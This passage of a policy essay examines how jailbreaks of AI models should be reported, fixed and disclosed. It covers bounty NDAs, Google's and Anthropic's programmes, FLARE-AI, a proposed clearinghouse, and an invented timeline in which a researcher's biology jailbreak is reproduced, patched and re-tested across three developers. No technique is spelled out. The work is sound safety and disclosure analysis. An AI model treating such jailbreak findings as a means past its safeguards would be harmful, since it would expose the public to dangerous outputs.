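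Researchers must therefore choose between being paid and being free to publish, and some skilled people probably decline the paid programmes for this reason. Users of the forum Hacker News criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty because its NDA would silence participants, who would have no recourse if the company rejected their findings. One user was interested in the subject but wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from forum comments how many good testers stay away, but a company would also have trouble counting them because they never apply.

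Anthropic holds other companies to a different standard when it reports the flaws. It says it aims to follow industry norms for disclosing software flaws that its models discover, and to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. It also set a deadline for releasing its documents on the flaws that Mythos Preview found, but its weapons bounty gives people who report flaws to Anthropic no such date.

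### Google's case against a bounty

In October 2025, Google announced a bounty for flaws in its AI products (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). It pays up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google says it excludes them because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it wants people to report them through the tools inside its products instead.

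A bounty suits a flaw that an engineer can reproduce and fix, but a jailbreak may reflect a weakness that no single change removes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in under three weeks only partly supports their claim, because the published result covers one technique, not a whole class.

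Google's argument is also about bounties, but a company can accept reports without paying for them. If a fix takes a long time, the developer has more reason to learn of the problem early. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither lets a person explain a technique rather than report a single bad answer, and neither guarantees a response.

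Even the scope of Google's programme is hard to establish. SecurityWeek reported that it excluded both jailbreaks and prompt injections. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them. The two accounts may use different definitions, but a researcher would have to work that out before reporting a finding.

### Legal protection for the person who reports

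Researchers who look for jailbreaks usually have to break a developer's usage policy, so the developer could close their accounts or even sue. Anthropic's May 2026 security bounty policy includes a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the company's rules. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to keep the researcher's name private unless the law requires otherwise.

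In return, researchers must do no more than they need to prove a flaw exists, and must not threaten to publish irresponsibly or demand payment as a condition of disclosure. Anthropic alone decides ("in our sole determination") whether someone acted in good faith. It supports the right to publish but asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation. It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation, so a company that never replied could in theory delay publication indefinitely.

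The larger difficulty is that the policy, which covers flaws in infrastructure and code, excludes jailbreaks and asks people to email them to a separate address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore exaggerate slightly, at least in Anthropic's case, when they write that a researcher outside the bounty has nowhere to send a weapons jailbreak. But it isn't clear that someone who uses the address gets the safe harbour, the three-day reply or any other protection in the policy.

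In many places it is a crime to possess or send sexual images of children, whatever the purpose, so a tester who attaches such images to a report as proof that a model produces them could commit an offence. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that only one gave guidance on this.

### Proposals for a shared system

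*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and others, proposes standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal safe harbours, and a way to pass each report to everyone affected.

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is an attempt to build part of this. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. OpenAI's reporting forms had as few as 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, had 53. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports, and 8 coordinated with other organisations.

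Researchers wanted a short form, but the companies needed details. For example, a developer cannot easily reproduce a flaw in "Claude" without knowing which version the researcher used and whether they used it on the website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. FLARE-AI therefore asks a few questions about the type of flaw and then shows only the fields that apply. The form has 17 to 30 fields in total, six of which are always required. The researcher can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, and the tool can route it into CERT/CC's process.

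FLARE-AI makes a report easier to write and send, but it can't make a company reply. To address this, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would handle jailbreaks roughly as CERT/CC handles software vulnerabilities. It would vet researchers, accept their reports all year and grade them by a common standard, with outside specialists checking the answers. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time and set a limited embargo. Participating companies would pay for rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

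Gleave's organisation does this kind of testing for OpenAI and for governments, so it might well benefit from such a system. The proposal also says companies could publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals without waiting for a new body. Published totals would include any cases where a company's leaders overruled the expert. NDAs would cover prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms after the fix or the deadline, and could always tell governments and other affected developers.

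CNAS would give the central role to the US government. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The two agencies would also receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variations, test it on other companies' models, grade it and authorise publication. This process could have helped in June 2026, when officials learned of the Fable 5 finding through a conversation with Amazon's chief executive.

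Government testers have classified knowledge that a private clearinghouse would lack, and the authority to make companies listen. But the NSA also gathers intelligence, and it may sometimes prefer to keep a working attack on a foreign model secret. CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the restrictions on Fable 5. If only these agencies could authorise publication, a government veto over researchers' work could replace the company's. An independent clearinghouse that notifies the government immediately and considers its requests for delay seems better.

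Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement that covers one step by letting them share jailbreaks and ways of blocking them. A company that receives a report can therefore warn the other members without asking the researcher to contact each one. But the agreement doesn't include developers outside the Forum, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for information on how much the members use it.

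### One jailbreak from report to publication

These proposals cover different steps, so they can be combined into one process. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, has released its model, and Vera Lind, an independent researcher, finds a technique that gets the model to answer forbidden biology questions. The same technique works on Norwell's hosted model and Pellam's open-weight model. These people, companies and figures are invented too.

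| Day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report | Lind sends the clearinghouse one report with her prompts, settings, dates and the model versions, and blacks out the harmful parts of the answers |
| 1 | Reply | The clearinghouse confirms receipt and asks her to stop testing dangerous questions |
| 2 to 4 | Reproduction | Staff ask each model 20 questions five times, and get harmful answers in 71 of 100 attempts at Larkfield, 58 at Norwell and 83 at Pellam |
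| 5 | Grading | Two biologists compare the answers with what other tools provide and rate the jailbreak as high in severity |
| 5 | Notice | The three developers, CAISI and AISI receive the report at the same time, and a 60-day embargo begins |
| 7 | Stopgap | Larkfield and Norwell block the known prompts and watch for accounts that use them |
| 30 | Fix | Larkfield installs a retrained classifier |
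| 33 | Re-test | Lind's old prompts fail every time, but her new variations work in 26 of 100 attempts |
| 50 | Second fix and re-test | A further set of variations works in 3 of 100 attempts |
| 65 | Publication | The embargo ends, and the clearinghouse and Lind publish a summary |

The clearinghouse reproduces the attack before it notifies anyone, so that companies don't waste time on false reports. In an emergency, such as when a technique is already spreading among criminals, it should send a warning on the first day and grade the attack afterwards.

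It notifies all three developers together because a fix can reveal the technique. If Larkfield learned of the jailbreak first and blocked it, attackers might notice the change, work out what Larkfield had blocked and try it on the other two developers' models. In CERT/CC's 2025 case, X received notice 33 days after the first group.

Disputes are most likely at the grading step. Say Norwell replies on day 8 that its model's answers contain nothing dangerous. Under the current system, Norwell would grade the finding itself, and its grade would be final. Under the proposed process, an independent biologist reviews the answers and upholds the rating on day 15. Norwell can still disagree, and the summary will report its objection, but objecting doesn't restart the clock. By day 65, Norwell's fix has reduced the success rate on new variations from 58 to 11 in 100.

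The re-test on day 33 is the step missing from the public record of the Inception case. Without it, Larkfield could truthfully have marked Lind's report "resolved" once the old prompts stopped working. Lind writes the new variations, but someone else should run them and count the results, since she has an interest in showing that her finding was hard to fix. The testers should also ask the model harmless biology questions to check that the new classifier doesn't block too much.

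The 60-day embargo is a judgement call. It is close to the 50 days most companies had in CERT/CC's case, and well over the time Anthropic took to block the Amazon technique. It might be too short for a developer that has to retrain the whole model, but the summary leaves out the technique, so an unfinished fix is not in itself a reason to delay the summary.

### What to publish and what to keep private

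Software users learn from a published vulnerability report that they need to install a patch. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install, because the developer changes the model for everyone. They need to know whether the product was unsafe, for how long, and whether the fix held, but not exactly how the jailbreak worked. This makes it easier to keep the dangerous part of a report secret while publishing other parts.

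| Information | Who has it during the embargo | What the public gets on day 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts | Lind, the clearinghouse, the developers and government testers | Nothing |
| Harmful answers | The graders, and the few staff who need them to train classifiers | The general subject only |
| Affected models | The same parties as for the prompts | Names and versions |
| Test results | The same parties | Attempts and successes, before and after each fix |
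| Severity | The same parties | The rating, the reasons and any dispute |
| Dates | The same parties | When each company received the report, replied and issued a fix |
| Lind's identity | The clearinghouse, and others if she agrees | Her name, if she agrees |

Lind could also protect her claim to the discovery by publishing a hash (digital fingerprint) of her report on day 0, as Anthropic did with documents on unpatched software flaws. If a company later denied that she had reported the jailbreak, an independent expert could check the report against the hash.

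The clearinghouse might release more about a cyber jailbreak, because security professionals often learn from a working technique and can repair the software it would be used against. It could publish the method some months after re-tests showed that it no longer worked on any major model. It should probably never publish the full prompts for a biology jailbreak, because nobody can patch the human body as they can software, and a technique that fails on today's models might still work on an old copy of an open model.

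### If the model is unreleased

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would accept reports only on released models. If Lind were a contractor testing Larkfield's next model, she would have signed an NDA and would report to Larkfield. The public would face no danger from that model yet, and Larkfield might have a good reason to keep its existence secret. Larkfield could delay the release until the fix passed a re-test, so it would not need an embargo.

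Some of the process should still apply. The technique might work on Norwell's model, which people are already using, so Lind's NDA should permit sending the technique to the clearinghouse without naming Larkfield's model. Norwell would then get the same warning as before. Government testers with access to the new model should hear about the finding before Larkfield decides on the release.

The public summary would appear in the system card on the day of release, with the same test results as for a released model. If Larkfield released the model without waiting for a re-test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 after AISI jailbroke it, the card should state that as plainly as OpenAI's did. If Larkfield shelved the model, there would be no system card, but it could publish a short account after a fixed period so that others could learn from the failure.

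### When a jailbreak won't stay fixed

A software patch usually closes a particular hole for good, whereas a classifier only makes an attack less likely to work. The next version of the model may also respond differently to the same attack. Since every set of guardrails can probably be beaten by some prompt, a process that waited for a perfect fix would never publish anything.

However, old jailbreaks become less useful. 0DIN, the bug bounty programme for AI models, tested successive Claude models against techniques in its catalogue. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because the suspension of Fable 5 cut the tests short. 0DIN also sells a tool for such testing. Still, the fall from 91 to 11 suggests that a developer can block most of a known set of jailbreaks even if it can't anticipate new ones.

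A clearinghouse could likewise run every technique in its collection against each new model and reopen a case when a technique worked again. If the Inception complaint is correct, a routine check like this would have caught the problem before the researcher did. It would also take little effort, since software can repeat old prompts and no new expertise is needed.

Such a collection would be dangerous to keep, because a thief could obtain attacks on every leading model and notes on which ones still worked. The clearinghouse would need security comparable to the developers', and it should delete harmful answers after they are graded. It could let each developer store and run the techniques for its own models, but then the developers would again be checking themselves. A better compromise may be to keep the prompts on machines without internet access and let a few vetted staff run the tests.

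### Secrecy, publicity and the temptation to sell

A company can cite the danger of publishing a jailbreak to protect its reputation. It benefits from announcing that its safeguards withstood thousands of hours of attack, and it loses that claim if a tester reveals a universal jailbreak. An NDA that still applies after a flaw is fixed lets the company decide whether the public learns of it. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some embarrassing findings. The fixed date in Lind's case would take the decision to publish away from the companies.

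Publishing too much would be worse than publishing too little in some cases. Attackers who read that 11 in 100 attempts still work on Norwell's model would know that a technique exists and where to look for it, though finding it might take them weeks. For the most severe findings, the clearinghouse could withhold the name of a still-vulnerable product for another 30 days. It should publish the rest on time and allow only one such delay, because repeated delays would give companies a reason to fix things slowly.

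Some researchers will ignore the process anyway, and may do so because they want attention sooner or have lost patience with a company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft's software as a warning of what can happen when a company makes legal threats or breaks its promises. Others could sell a jailbreak to criminals, a risk that Anthropic itself has linked to the lack of well-paid legitimate channels. Rewards and a reliable reply would give an undecided researcher a reason to choose the legal route, though they would not stop a determined seller. Anthropic's cyber programme lets researchers publish their findings but does not offer this financial incentive.

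### Reports as evidence in court

A report can also create legal risk for the company that receives it. If someone later used Lind's technique to hurt people, the victims' lawyers could show that Larkfield had known about it for months. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, legal scholars warned in 2024 that a record of known risks might help plaintiffs prove negligence. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company never acknowledge such an email. No evidence shows that this is why xAI did not answer Barton-Cooper, and having too few staff to read the inbox would explain it equally well.

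A clearinghouse's records would show when it notified each company of a jailbreak. Ignoring the report would then no longer help the company, and its best defence would be to fix the problem quickly. The same records might discourage companies from joining. FLARE-AI already faces this difficulty, since it depends on developers choosing to take part. Lawmakers could help by treating a quick, documented response as evidence of reasonable care. They could also require developers to accept reports, since the laws now in force mostly cover incidents that have already caused harm.

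Lind also needs protection. Developers that join should promise not to sue or ban anyone who reports through the clearinghouse and follows its rules. The promise should explicitly cover jailbreaks. It should also cover tests on all their models, because she can't learn whether a technique works on Norwell's product without trying it there. For material that is illegal to possess, the form should include an instruction to describe what happened and attach nothing.

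### Open weights

Pellam's open-weight model is the hardest part of the case. Pellam can train a corrected version, publish it and ask the cloud companies that host the old one to switch. Even if it does all this by day 40, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who has stripped out the model's refusals doesn't need Lind's technique.

For this reason, the embargo protects the public much less in Pellam's case than in Larkfield's. It still gives the hosting companies time to add their own classifiers, which would stop casual users who don't run models themselves. Pellam should also learn what information its model produced, because that is relevant to whether it should publish the next model's weights.

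The government testers can do more with the warning than Pellam can. CNAS suggests that when a jailbreak unlocks a dangerous ability, the government should help protect whatever an attacker would target. If the answers concerned making a pathogen, officials could warn companies that sell synthetic DNA to check certain orders more carefully. Officials could begin on day 5, when they receive the report, and would have to continue as long as people kept copies of the old model.
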